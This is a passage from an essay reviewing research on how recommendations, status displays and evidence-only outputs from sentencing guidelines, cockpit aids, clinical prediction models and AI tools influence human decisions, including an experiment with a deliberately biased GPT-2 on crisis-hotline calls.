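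The guidelines combine the seriousness of the offence with the defendant's criminal record to give a range, such as 70 to 87 months. At first, judges had to stay within the range unless they had a recognised ground for a *departure*. In 2005, in *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court held that this system violated the right to a jury trial, because it let facts that no jury had found raise the maximum sentence a judge could impose. The Court's remedy was to make the guidelines advisory (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *Preliminary Quarterly Data Report*). Judges still have to calculate the range, but they can now choose a sentence outside it, called a *variance*, after considering the general purposes of sentencing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) describes the guidelines as the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence.

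Figures from the U.S. Sentencing Commission show how often judges stayed within the range in the past decade.

| Fiscal year | Within the range | Variances |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 48.6% | 25.5% |
| 2018 | 51.0% | 25.0% |
| 2020 | 50.4% | 26.3% |
| 2022 | 41.9% | 32.2% |
| 2024 | 45.7% | 33.0% |
| 2025 | 51.5% | 31.2% |

Most of the remaining sentences were departures, including reductions for defendants who helped the prosecution. The prosecution proposed or agreed to some of the sentences below the range, so not all of them show a judge rejecting the guidelines. The Commission's table *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* separates these cases from the rest. Some of the growth in variances also came from sentences that would earlier have been called departures. The National Law Review explains that courts increasingly used variances in place of departures, partly because a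 variance did not require advance notice to the parties. In November 2025, after the period in the table, the Commission removed departures as a separate step, so later figures will not be directly comparable.

The share of sentences within the range fell by more than eight percentage points between 2020 and 2022 and then recovered, although the guidelines were advisory throughout. A change in the mix of cases could explain some of this. According to The Federal Docket's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Releases 3rd Quarter Data* (2025), immigration offences made up 35.7 per cent of sentences in the first nine months of fiscal year 2025. If judges stayed within the range in 70 per cent of immigration cases and 40 per cent of others, an increase in immigration cases from 25 to 36 per cent of the total would raise the overall share from 47.5 to about 51 per cent, with no change in how any judge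 sentences.

Like adherence in bail cases, the share of sentences within the range includes those that judges would have given anyway. It also misses partial influence. Suppose a judge would have given 40 months, sees a range of 70 to 87 and gives 60. The Commission counts her sentence as outside the range, although the range raised it by 20 months. Lawyers can also negotiate over charges and facts with the range in mind, so the range may affect a case before it reaches the judge.

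Researchers can learn more by comparing sentences before and after a state introduces guidelines. *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines* does this for American states, some of which let judges ignore the guidelines while others expect a reason for departing. It finds that guidelines can contribute to shorter sentences, smaller differences between judges and smaller racial disparities. Differences between judges would shrink if many of them moved part of the way towards a common amount. But as with Kentucky's bail law, other reforms made at the same time could explain part of the change.

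### Ranges and past sentences

A range has no single point for a judge to move towards. If the judge inclined to 24 months sees a range of 30 to 42 and gives 30, her weight of advice is 0.5 measured against the midpoint and 1 measured against the lower end. A judge inclined to 33 months is already inside the range and may not move. For her, the range works more like a yes-or-no recommendation that she already meets than like a target.

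The ends of a range can be anchors too. Englich cites experiments on compensation claims in which a legal maximum, meant to restrain awards, increased them. In another experiment, a high cap on punitive damages made awards larger and more variable than no cap did. When the law students saw widely separated demands, their average sentence barely changed, but they disagreed more. A very wide range might have the same effect if some judges start from its bottom and others from its top. This is an extrapolation, because the students saw two opposing demands, whereas a range comes from one source that presents everything within it as acceptable. None of these experiments compared a single figure, a range and a full distribution as advice on the same case.

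A *sentencing information system* shows a judge the distribution of sentences that other judges have imposed in similar cases, without recommending any of them. The criminologists Anthony Doob and Norman Park developed one for Canadian judges in the 1980s. Few judges used it much, and it did not last. According to Doob, this was because judges had little interest in what their colleagues were imposing and looked to the appeal courts for guidance instead.

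In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Strathclyde, including Neil Hutton and Cyrus Tata, built a sentencing system for Scotland's High Court. Judges helped decide which features made cases similar, but the system fell out of use after the court service took it over in the early 2000s. Judges did not have to consult it or explain sentences that differed from the usual pattern.

The system in New South Wales is still in use. The state's Judicial Commission has offered sentencing statistics since around 1990, and now provides them in the same database as judgments, legislation and guidance for judges. Judges can therefore come across the statistics during their normal research, and lawyers can cite them in argument. Even heavy use would not show how much the statistics change sentences, for the same reason that a high adherence rate doesn't.

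In principle, a judge can learn more from a distribution of past sentences than from a recommended amount. If half of similar offenders received between 12 and 30 months, she can see that 24 is ordinary and that her colleagues disagree widely. But if the screen highlights the median, the anchoring experiments suggest that it could pull her sentence towards it even if nobody recommends it. Australia's High Court addressed the legal side of this problem in *Hili v The Queen* (2010), holding that past sentences can show what range courts have used, but not that the range is correct.

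## Commands and descriptions in cockpits, operating rooms and emergency calls

A pilot who sees a warning of ice on the aircraft's tail may have only seconds to decide what to do. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) divides her task into noticing the ice, diagnosing the problem, choosing a response and carrying it out. A status display helps with the diagnosis, while a command display also gives her the response, so she doesn't have to work it out.

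### The step that a command saves

With a command display, the pilot doesn't have to choose a response herself. This makes the response faster and keeps a pilot with the right diagnosis from choosing the wrong response. But choosing also gives her a chance to notice that the diagnosis is wrong. Ice on the tail tends to shake the control column, while ice on the wings tends to shake the whole airframe. If a status display shows tail ice while the airframe is shaking, a pilot who is thinking about the tail may notice the mismatch. If a command display shows only "retract flaps", she has to work out which kind of ice the instruction is for before she can notice it.

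Suppose a pilot always obeys a command display, and the command is right whenever the diagnosis behind it is right. Suppose also that she picks the right response 85 per cent of the time when she knows where the ice is. If the diagnosis is right in 90 per cent of cases, she responds correctly in 90 per cent of cases with the command display. With a status display, she responds correctly in at most 85 per cent, even if she catches every wrong diagnosis.

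If the diagnosis is right in only 70 per cent of cases, she responds correctly 70 per cent of the time with the command display. With the status display, her share of right responses is

*0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × c × 0.85,*

where *c* is the share of wrong diagnoses that she catches and corrects. The status display is better if she catches more than about 41 per cent of them. The choice of format therefore depends on how often the algorithm is wrong and how good the person is at noticing.

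### Ice on the wings or the tail

Pilots often have little to check an icing display against. In a survey by Bragg and colleagues, 93 per cent of the 386 regional airline pilots who answered relied mainly on looking for ice. But pilots can't always see surfaces such as the tail, especially at night. Confusing wing icing with tail icing is dangerous because they call for nearly opposite responses. A pilot normally recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tail stall by pulling back and retracting the flaps.

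Crocoll and Coury (1990) found in an early comparison that wrong advice did more harm as a command than as a status display. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested both formats on 27 commercial pilots. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. There was ice on the wings in eight approaches, on the tail in eight, and none in four. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display of where the ice was, and nine had a command display of how to respond. The information was right 70 per cent of the time.

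Pilots with either display did better than unaided pilots when the information was right, and worse when it was wrong. Bragg and colleagues report stalls in 30 per cent of cases without an aid, 18 per cent with accurate information and 89 per cent with inaccurate information. If these rates hold across all the icing approaches, pilots using an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time would stall in about 39 per cent of approaches (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), more than with no aid. An aid would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time to match the stall rate without one.

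Those rates combine the two displays. When the information was wrong, pilots with the command display did worse than those with the status display, particularly in unfamiliar icing conditions. The status display reduced the harm from a wrong diagnosis but did not prevent it. Each group had only nine pilots, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The aid was also wrong three times in ten, which is a harsh test of commands.

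Bragg and colleagues conclude that a command display may be preferable when a pilot has to act immediately, as in a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They favour a status display when a wrong action would be very harmful or the pilot has more time. Their advice doesn't settle which display to use when the pilot has to act immediately and a wrong action would be very harmful, as in a stall close to the ground.

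Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, looked across 18 experiments for the effects of a system's *degree of automation*. This rises when the machine takes over a later stage of the task, such as choosing an action instead of analysing the situation, or does more of the work within a stage. According to Johnson's (2025) summary, people with more automation perform better and have less work in routine conditions, but they are less aware of the situation and recover less well from failures. The icing results fit this pattern, but the measure combines both kinds of increase, so it can't isolate the effect of changing a status display into a command.

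Researchers still disagree about how far such results apply outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use them to predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think these workplaces behave in essentially unpredictable ways. They would rather develop design principles from research in those settings. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answers similar criticism by arguing that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model can help designers.

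### Nausea after surgery

Researchers at University Medical Center Utrecht have tried both formats with real patients. In *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) compare two studies of a model that predicts whether a patient will feel sick or vomit after surgery. In a randomised trial, anaesthetists saw only the probability. In a later study, they also saw a treatment recommendation.

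The model starts from 0.12 and subtracts 0.017 for each year of the patient's age, 0.50 for a smoker and 1.16 for somebody going home the same day. It adds 0.36 for a woman, 0.60 for a history of motion sickness or nausea after surgery, 0.48 for abdominal or middle-ear surgery, and 0.35 for an inhaled anaesthetic. The total, *s*, becomes a probability through the formula

*p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).*

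For example, a 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and gets motion sickness is having abdominal surgery with an inhaled anaesthetic, and will stay in hospital afterwards. Her *s* is 1.23, so her risk is 77 per cent. Her anaesthetist can choose from four preventive measures: three drugs, and an intravenous anaesthetic instead of the inhaled one. In earlier trials, preventive drugs reduced the risk by roughly 30 per cent. If each measure does the same, one lowers her risk to about 54 per cent and two lower it to about 38. The anaesthetist can't tell from the 77 per cent figure whether a third measure is worth the possible side effects, which include heart-rhythm problems and high blood sugar.

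The trial ran from March 2006 to December 2007 and involved 79 anaesthetists and more than 12,000 patients. The researchers randomised the anaesthetists instead of the patients, because a doctor who saw predictions for some patients might get better at estimating the risk for the rest. One group saw each patient's predicted risk on a screen throughout the operation. They also attended teaching sessions and later received feedback on their own patients, so the trial tested the predictions combined with teaching and feedback. The other group worked as usual. The analysis covered the 57 anaesthetists who had each treated at least 50 patients, and 11,613 patients in all.

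The table gives raw results for some of the trial's ten risk bands.

| Predicted risk | Measures per patient, usual care | Measures per patient, risk shown | Nausea or vomiting, usual care | Nausea or vomiting, risk shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–18% | 0.26 | 0.20 | 18% | 20% |
| 33–37% | 0.64 | 0.63 | 38% | 34% |
| 52–59% | 0.91 | 1.21 | 64% | 58% |
| 59–81% | 1.02 | 1.51 | 69% | 68% |
| All patients | 0.66 | 0.75 | 43% | 41% |

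Anaesthetists who saw the predicted risk gave more anti-nausea drugs to high-risk patients and slightly fewer to low-risk ones. Using a regression that takes predicted risk into account, the researchers estimated that use increased overall by a factor of 2.0 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 2.4). The raw increase is much smaller, only about half even in the highest risk band. Nausea and vomiting hardly changed, with an odds ratio of 0.97 (interval 0.87 to 1.10), where 1 means no difference.

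The researchers suggest three possible reasons. The model may not have predicted well enough to improve on the anaesthetists' own judgement. When one patient in a pair got sick and the other didn't, it had given the sick patient the higher risk only 68 per cent of the time. Anaesthetists rarely used more than two measures, even for patients who may have needed more. The drugs may also work less well in ordinary patients than in the high-risk groups that earlier trials often studied.

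Giving too few drugs doesn't easily explain the result in the highest band. Patients in that band received about half a preventive measure more on average. If each measure prevented 30 per cent of cases, nausea should have fallen from 69 to about 59 per cent, but it fell only to 68 per cent. These raw figures exclude the 30 per cent of patients with incomplete follow-up, but they suggest the extra treatment did less than expected.

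In *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015), Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues then added recommendations based largely on international guidelines. They compared 1,483 inpatients treated before or after the change. Afterwards, anaesthetists gave 0.5 more preventive drugs to patients at greater risk (interval 0.4 to 0.6). This time nausea and vomiting fell, with an odds ratio of 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) overall and 0.45 (0.28 to 0.72) for high-risk patients. An odds ratio of 0.45 would lower a 60 per cent risk to about 40 per cent.

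Of these studies, the second comes closest to a real-world test of adding a recommendation to the same prediction, but its design is weaker than the trial's because anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the fall in nausea. Of the 42 senior anaesthetists who took part, 34 had also been in the trial and had received its results, which may have led them to prescribe more. That would distort the before-and-after comparison only if it affected the later period more than the earlier one. The patients also differed, because only the trial included people going home the same day.

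The benefit is also puzzlingly large. If each drug cuts the risk by 30 per cent, half an extra drug per patient should lower a 60 per cent risk to about 51 per cent, not 40. The confidence interval is just wide enough to include this smaller fall, so chance may explain the gap. Kappen and colleagues consider the recommendation a plausible cause, because the changes in treatment and nausea both depended on the predicted risk. That makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a new enthusiasm for treating high-risk patients.

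Even if the second study's recommendations caused the whole improvement, the saved step might not be the only reason. The recommendations also included the guidelines' view of how much treatment a given risk deserves, which the bare probability didn't. In the trial's teaching sessions, anaesthetists had learned how well the drugs worked but not how many to give at each level of risk, so the recommendations may have taught them this.

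The anaesthetists' accounts support the effort explanation. In interviews and a survey after the trial, they said that combining a probability with their clinical experience was hard work, especially since they usually made these decisions by intuition. Kappen, Van Loon and colleagues (2016) also report that nausea was not one of the anaesthetists' main concerns, and that the model did not weigh the drugs' benefits against their risks. A doctor with more urgent concerns may not get round to working out what a probability of 77 per cent implies.

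Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues argue that a hospital trying to eliminate nausea should recommend treatment at lower levels of risk. Current advice moves partly in that direction. In *Prophylaxis and treatment of postoperative nausea and vomiting*, Kovac and Choksi (2026) recommend a combination of preventive drugs for adults and children. As more patients receive the same treatment, the prediction can contribute less to treatment decisions, whatever its format.

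### Police or medical help

Doctors in Utrecht had reasonable grounds to follow the recommendations. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the advice is unfair. They recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university mailing lists.

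Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis hotline, all about men in a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim, but kept the other facts of each call the same.

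A baseline group of 102 clinicians and 108 non-experts decided without advice. The other participants received advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to train one version to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The other version suggested the police equally often for each racial and religious group. Some participants saw the advice as an instruction, such as a message that they should call for police help. Others saw a flag for risk of violence when the model suggested the police, and no flag when it suggested medical help.

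The next table shows how much a suggestion to call the police raised the odds that participants did so, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Advice | Clinicians | Odds ratio | Non-experts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, unbiased model | 87 | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 114 | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) |
| Instruction, biased model | 90 | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 103 | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) |
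| Flag, unbiased model | 80 | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 94 | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) |
| Flag, biased model | 79 | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) | 97 | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |

If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 40 per cent of cases, an odds ratio of 2.74 raises this to about 65 per cent, and one of 1.57 raises it to about 51 per cent.

Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts were more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. With instructions from the biased model, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 54 per cent higher for African-American men than for white men, and 49 per cent higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Non-experts' odds were 55 and 72 per cent higher, respectively. Participants who saw the biased model's output as flags showed no significant difference in either comparison.

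The lack of a significant effect with flags is weaker evidence than it sounds. Among clinicians, the interval for African-American men with biased flags runs from 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the effect of 1.54 that the instructions had. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that flags produced less bias against Muslim men than instructions did, but for African-American men the difference could be due to chance when clinicians and non-experts are analysed separately. In MIT EECS's article *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, Adam describes the harm as limited, "though not necessarily eliminated".

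The flag also had less influence than an instruction when the model was unbiased. Non-experts largely ignored it, with an odds ratio of 1.18 compared with 2.87 for an instruction. Clinicians did respond to the flag, but apparently less than to an instruction, although the intervals overlap. It is harder to tell whether the flag was less useful, because Adam and colleagues measured how far participants followed the advice and whether they treated the groups equally, not how often they made the right choice. An unbiased model can still be wrong about which men are dangerous, so ignoring the flag would have made decisions worse if the advice was accurate, but perhaps not if it was poor.

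The model's instructions had this extra influence even though they saved participants very little thinking. The task guidelines already linked a risk of violence to calling the police, so participants who saw a flag had little left to work out. Adam suggests that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, while a flag lets people consider the situation for themselves. The groups also differed in more than wording. When the model would have suggested medical help, participants in the flag groups saw nothing, and a missing flag is easier to overlook than a sentence recommending an ambulance.

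Fear of blame may have led Kentucky's judges to follow the state's recommendation, but it can hardly explain the difference here, since nobody would hold participants responsible for what happened to an imaginary caller. A recommendation can therefore influence people even when their reputations are not at risk. The biased instructions also changed decisions when the relevant facts were the same, which is close to working as a rule. But participants did not know that the model might be biased, so they may have trusted it as evidence instead of obeying it against their own judgement.

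The baseline result is also limited because the summaries stated race and religion openly. One, for example, noted that a man had taken no drugs because he was a practising Muslim. A name, voice or photograph might have brought out prejudices that these descriptions did not. If so, a flag that left people to use their own judgement would also let their biases affect the decision.

### Passing on good and bad advice

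These results are easier to reconcile if a recommendation makes people act more like the algorithm, whether the algorithm is good or bad. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the advice is right, *h* the share in which the person would be right alone, and *f* the share in which she adopts the advice. If she adopts good and bad advice equally often, then

*share of right decisions = f × q + (1 − f) × h.*

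Suppose a decision-maker would be right 70 per cent of the time alone, and adopts 80 per cent of commands but only 30 per cent of flags. If the advice is right 90 per cent of the time, she makes the right decision in 86 per cent of cases with commands and 76 per cent with flags. If the advice is right only half the time, the figures are 54 and 64 per cent. In this example, using flags reduces the harm from bad advice but also reduces the benefit of good advice.

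A description is more useful if it helps people tell good advice from bad. Sarter and Schroeder's study of pilots provides some evidence that it can, because both displays helped when they were right and the status display did less harm than the command display when it was wrong. In the hotline experiment, clinicians responded to the unbiased model's flags but not to the biased model's, which might mean that they recognised the biased flags as unreasonable. Adam and colleagues point out that the biased model suggested calling the police more often, so clinicians may have noticed that it was raising too many alarms. Non-experts did not respond significantly to either kind of flag, which looks more like ignoring the output than judging it well.

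Prediction-only outputs can also reflect values, because somebody has to decide which risks the screen shows and how high a risk must be to trigger a flag. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, argues that even purely descriptive systems can favour goals their users don't share. A hotline manager who lowers the cut-off for a violence flag will probably get more calls to the police, even though the screen never recommends calling them.

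People who act on the same output may want it in different formats. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (2024), Blythe, Naicker and colleagues interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals that use a score to warn staff when a patient is getting worse. Doctors found the score arbitrary and preferred the probability of a specific event, such as heart or lung failure. Nurses were more interested in recommendations on how to respond to each score. Some clinicians worried that set responses discouraged critical thinking and made staff reluctant to depart from the model's recommendations.

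Once the score reaches a set level, hospital rules require the nurse to examine the patient and, if the risk is high enough, notify a doctor. The doctor then has to work out what is wrong and decide whether to change the treatment. The score is therefore close to a command for the nurse, while for the doctor it is one piece of evidence.

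## Showing evidence in place of a recommendation

Software could give the Brisbane doctors an evidence-only output, which shows the signs for and against each possible diagnosis, instead of naming one. Some researchers see such outputs as a way to keep people from following bad recommendations, but experiments have had conflicting results.

### Bluster and Prudence

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, and for and against any alternative you raise, but never gives you an answer. In a survey at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

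Miller thinks most decision-support software behaves like Bluster, and proposes *evaluative AI*, which would behave like Prudence. The person chooses a *hypothesis*, such as a diagnosis, and the software shows the evidence for and against it.

One of his two reasons is that recommendations take control away from the person. The software selects the option to discuss, and its explanation usually gives reasons for that option. A doctor who suspects something else learns why the software ruled out her idea, but not what evidence supports it.

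The other reason is that recommendations don't match how people reason. According to the research Miller relies on, experts use intuition to narrow a problem down to a few hypotheses and then look for evidence to test them. A recommendation makes them judge the software's reasoning as well as the patient's symptoms. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best trainees quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. The study supports his account of good reasoning, but it doesn't show that software can make other trainees reason the same way.

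Miller sketches a screen for diagnosing marks on the skin. The software highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, she sees that the mark's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its uneven shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. Highlighting only three diagnoses still involves a judgement, and a doctor may overlook the right one if it is among the other four.

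Miller intends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions, where the person is accountable and has time to think. He acknowledges that it will probably take more effort to use than a recommendation, and that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too.

### Adding up the evidence

To display evidence, the software needs a measure of how strongly each fact counts. One such measure is the *weight of evidence*:

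*weight of evidence = log [P(e given h) / P(e given not-h)].*

Here *h* is the hypothesis and *e* is the fact. The weight is positive if the fact is more common when the hypothesis is true, and negative if it is more common when the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a mark on a patient's skin bleeds and has recently changed colour, and the doctor is considering basal cell carcinoma. Say that 60 per cent of these cancers bleed, compared with 15 per cent of other marks, and that 20 per cent have recently changed colour, compared with 40 per cent of other marks. (These figures are invented.) Using logarithms to base 2, the weights are

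*bleeding: log₂(0.60/0.15) = +2*

*change of colour: log₂(0.20/0.40) = −1.*

Each positive unit doubles the odds of cancer and each negative unit halves them, so the bleeding (+2) multiplies the odds by four and the change of colour (−1) halves them. The doctor can add the two weights if the signs are independent both among basal cell carcinomas and among other marks. The total is then +1, which doubles the odds. If half of the marks she sees are basal cell carcinomas, the probability rises from 50 to 67 per cent. If only one in ten are, it rises from 10 to about 18 per cent.

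Adding up the weights for each hypothesis nearly produces a recommendation. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, point out that if all the hypotheses are equally likely to begin with, software can choose its answer by picking the one with the largest total. A person who sees every weight but not the answer can then find it by adding. The total doesn't settle what to do about the mark, since a doctor might take a biopsy at a probability of 18 per cent if missing a cancer would be much worse than a needless biopsy. But when the decision is only to name the most likely answer, as in most of the experiments, a person who adds up the weights has a recommendation.

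The separate weights are still useful when the person has information that the software lacks. Suppose the patient mentions that he cut the mark while shaving. The cut explains the bleeding, so the doctor can drop the weight for bleeding, and the total falls from +1 to −1. If she started from even odds, the probability falls from 67 to 33 per cent. If the screen had shown only "67 per cent", she could not have known how much of that figure came from the bleeding. Le and colleagues build this into their formula by multiplying each weight by the importance the person gives it, which can be zero.

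Adding the weights can mislead if the facts are related. If marks that bleed usually also have a scab, adding the weights for both signs counts much the same fact twice. With three or more hypotheses, the totals are usually only approximate. Construction quality and location might be unrelated among houses of the same price class, but they would still tend to go together among all houses that aren't cheap, because the expensive ones are often both well built and well located.

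### Explanations without an answer

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people think harder about an explanation if they don't also get the answer. Participants chose which of two meals had more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each nutrition fact was relevant to three questions. Participants answered the first before getting any help, the second with help, and the third afterwards to show whether they had learned the fact.

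In an experiment with 251 people, a recommendation with an explanation improved participants' choices, but they learned no more than they did without help. In another experiment, 221 people saw only explanations, such as a note that avocados are a significant source of fat. The explanations improved their choices and helped them learn, and a repeat of the experiment with 300 people had the same result. Learning matters if people will later have to decide without the software or notice when it is wrong.

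The simulated AI in these experiments was always right, although participants were told it might not be. The results therefore don't show whether hiding the recommendation protects people from bad advice. The explanations also came close to giving the answer. A person who has to find the fattier meal and reads that avocados are fatty will probably choose the meal with avocado.

### House prices and incomes

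Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The study's model was right about six houses and wrong about the other six, but participants did not know this. They all saw six facts about each house, along with one of three outputs from the model.

| Output | People | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Brier score |
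|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted price, with the evidence about it | 102 | 82% | 74% | 0.290 |
| Evidence about the predicted price, with the prediction hidden | 99 | 59% | 54% | 0.295 |
| Evidence about all three prices, with the prediction hidden | 101 | 76% | 53% | 0.267 |

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between how confident people were and whether they were right, so lower is better. Someone who is 80 per cent confident scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong.

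Participants who saw evidence about all three prices agreed with the model much less often when it was wrong, and only slightly less often when it was right, than participants who saw a prediction. They were therefore better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Participants who saw evidence about a price without knowing which one rejected right and wrong predictions about equally often. All three groups took about 18 minutes.

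It isn't clear that hiding the prediction caused the improvement, because the most successful group also saw evidence about two more prices than the others. Separating the two effects would have required a group that saw the prediction and all of the evidence. The experiment also had no group that worked without help, so it can't show whether any of the outputs improved on people's own judgement.

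The model's poor accuracy also favoured a format that made people follow it less. On the figures in the table, showing the prediction would have produced more right answers than showing all of the evidence if the model had been right more than about 76 per cent of the time. This assumes that participants who rejected a wrong prediction were equally good at finding the right price in both groups. The threshold would be lower if many of them chose another wrong price. People might also respond differently to a more accurate model.

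Evidence can be as misleading as a recommendation. Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their answers. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and some of it counted strongly against a high one. All participants chose "medium", but the price was high.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. He registered his predictions in advance and analysed the answers of 375 people in Germany. Each participant read 20 facts about each of four people, such as age, education and whether they worked part-time, and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income.

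| Output | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Suggested probability | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Suggested probability and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, behind buttons | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The suggested probability counts as a recommended amount here because participants had to answer with a probability. Always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25, and the model alone scored 0.178. The version with buttons, Kornowicz's test of Miller's proposal, had the worst average score. But the differences between the five groups could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that any output helped or harmed.

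Kornowicz concludes that participants engaged only superficially with the evidence, but 57 of the 91 people with buttons opened the evidence on both sides for all four estimates. When they later described how they had decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 of the 20 characteristics, compared with 3.1 among people without help. They may have relied on the software for some of their thinking.

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Le and colleagues' comparison most closely matches the one between Kornowicz's two groups that saw the evidence immediately, one with a suggested probability and one without. The group without the suggestion scored slightly better (0.185 compared with 0.201), as in the house-price experiment, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The poor result came from the group that had to ask for the evidence. Le and colleagues' participants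 also chose which price to examine, but Kornowicz notes that their screen showed some evidence from the start.

The tasks also differed in how much the extra evidence could add. An income is either above the median or not, so evidence against one answer is evidence for the other. Kornowicz's participants could therefore see both sides whether or not they had a suggested probability. With three house prices, evidence about one price is less useful for comparing the other two. Kornowicz's model was also right about 15 of the 20 people in his sample, so following it was a better strategy than in the house-price experiment. He considers his task more objective, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that judging house prices is somewhat subjective.

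Kornowicz paid participants £3 plus a bonus of up to £6 for four accurate estimates, to imitate a high-stakes decision. Le and colleagues paid £4, plus £2 for getting at least nine of the 12 houses right. Miller expects evidence to be most useful when the stakes are high, so the larger bonus can't easily explain why Kornowicz found no benefit. A lack of practice might explain it, because Kornowicz's participants made only four estimates and got no feedback until the end, while Le and colleagues' participants had three practice houses before the 12 that counted.

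Neither experiment involved experts. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the weight of evidence to images of skin cancer, which is closer to what Miller had in mind, but Kornowicz notes that nobody had tested that tool with users.

### Ships and word puzzles

More recent experiments suggest that evidence helps in some cases and not in others. In *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025), 275 people watched for illegal fishing. In six scenarios, they predicted which of three ports a ship was heading for and judged whether the Coast Guard should intervene. Some saw the AI's answer with an explanation, some also saw its probabilities, and others saw only the strongest evidence for and against each possibility.

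In the two simple scenarios, people with only the evidence predicted the port less accurately than people who saw the answer without probabilities. In three of the four complex scenarios, they predicted it more accurately. The results for the Coast Guard decision were mixed. When predicting the port, people with only the evidence were less likely to be misled when the AI was wrong, but they made more mistakes when it was right. The AI was right only half the time, and with just six scenarios, it is hard to separate the effect of complexity from the effect of the AI being right or wrong. Alshehri and colleagues also warn that evidence can guide people towards the AI's answer even if they never see that answer.

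An output can also change which mistakes people make without changing their overall accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Participants had no help, only evidence, or an AI recommendation in one of three versions. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before saying the theme was there.

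Benk and Miller measured this with the *criterion*, a number that is higher for people who demand more evidence before saying yes. It was 1.16 for people without help. A recommendation alone lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. For somebody moderately good at telling the two kinds of puzzle apart (a sensitivity, or *d′*, of 1), the larger drop, from 1.16 to 0.82, would raise the share of real themes she finds from 25 to 37 per cent and her false alarms from 5 to 9 per cent.

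Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias" and compare a false alarm to accusing an innocent suspect. But people without help were so cautious that they would have missed many real themes. If a missed theme is much worse than a false alarm, the recommendation moved people in the right direction.

With evidence alone, the criterion fell by only 0.09, which was not a significant difference from having no help. But the standard error was 0.06, so the true fall could be as large as the 0.19 for a recommendation alone. People who had the evidence also took longer, spending 48.5 seconds on each puzzle compared with 28.9 seconds for people with only a recommendation.

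### A list of possible diagnoses

Showing several answers is a simpler way to keep people from fixating on one. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. A control group of 24 had no help, and the others saw diagnoses from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats.

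| Output | Radiologists | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no help | Adherence when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, likeliest first | 30 | 65% (first), 80% (any of the five) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

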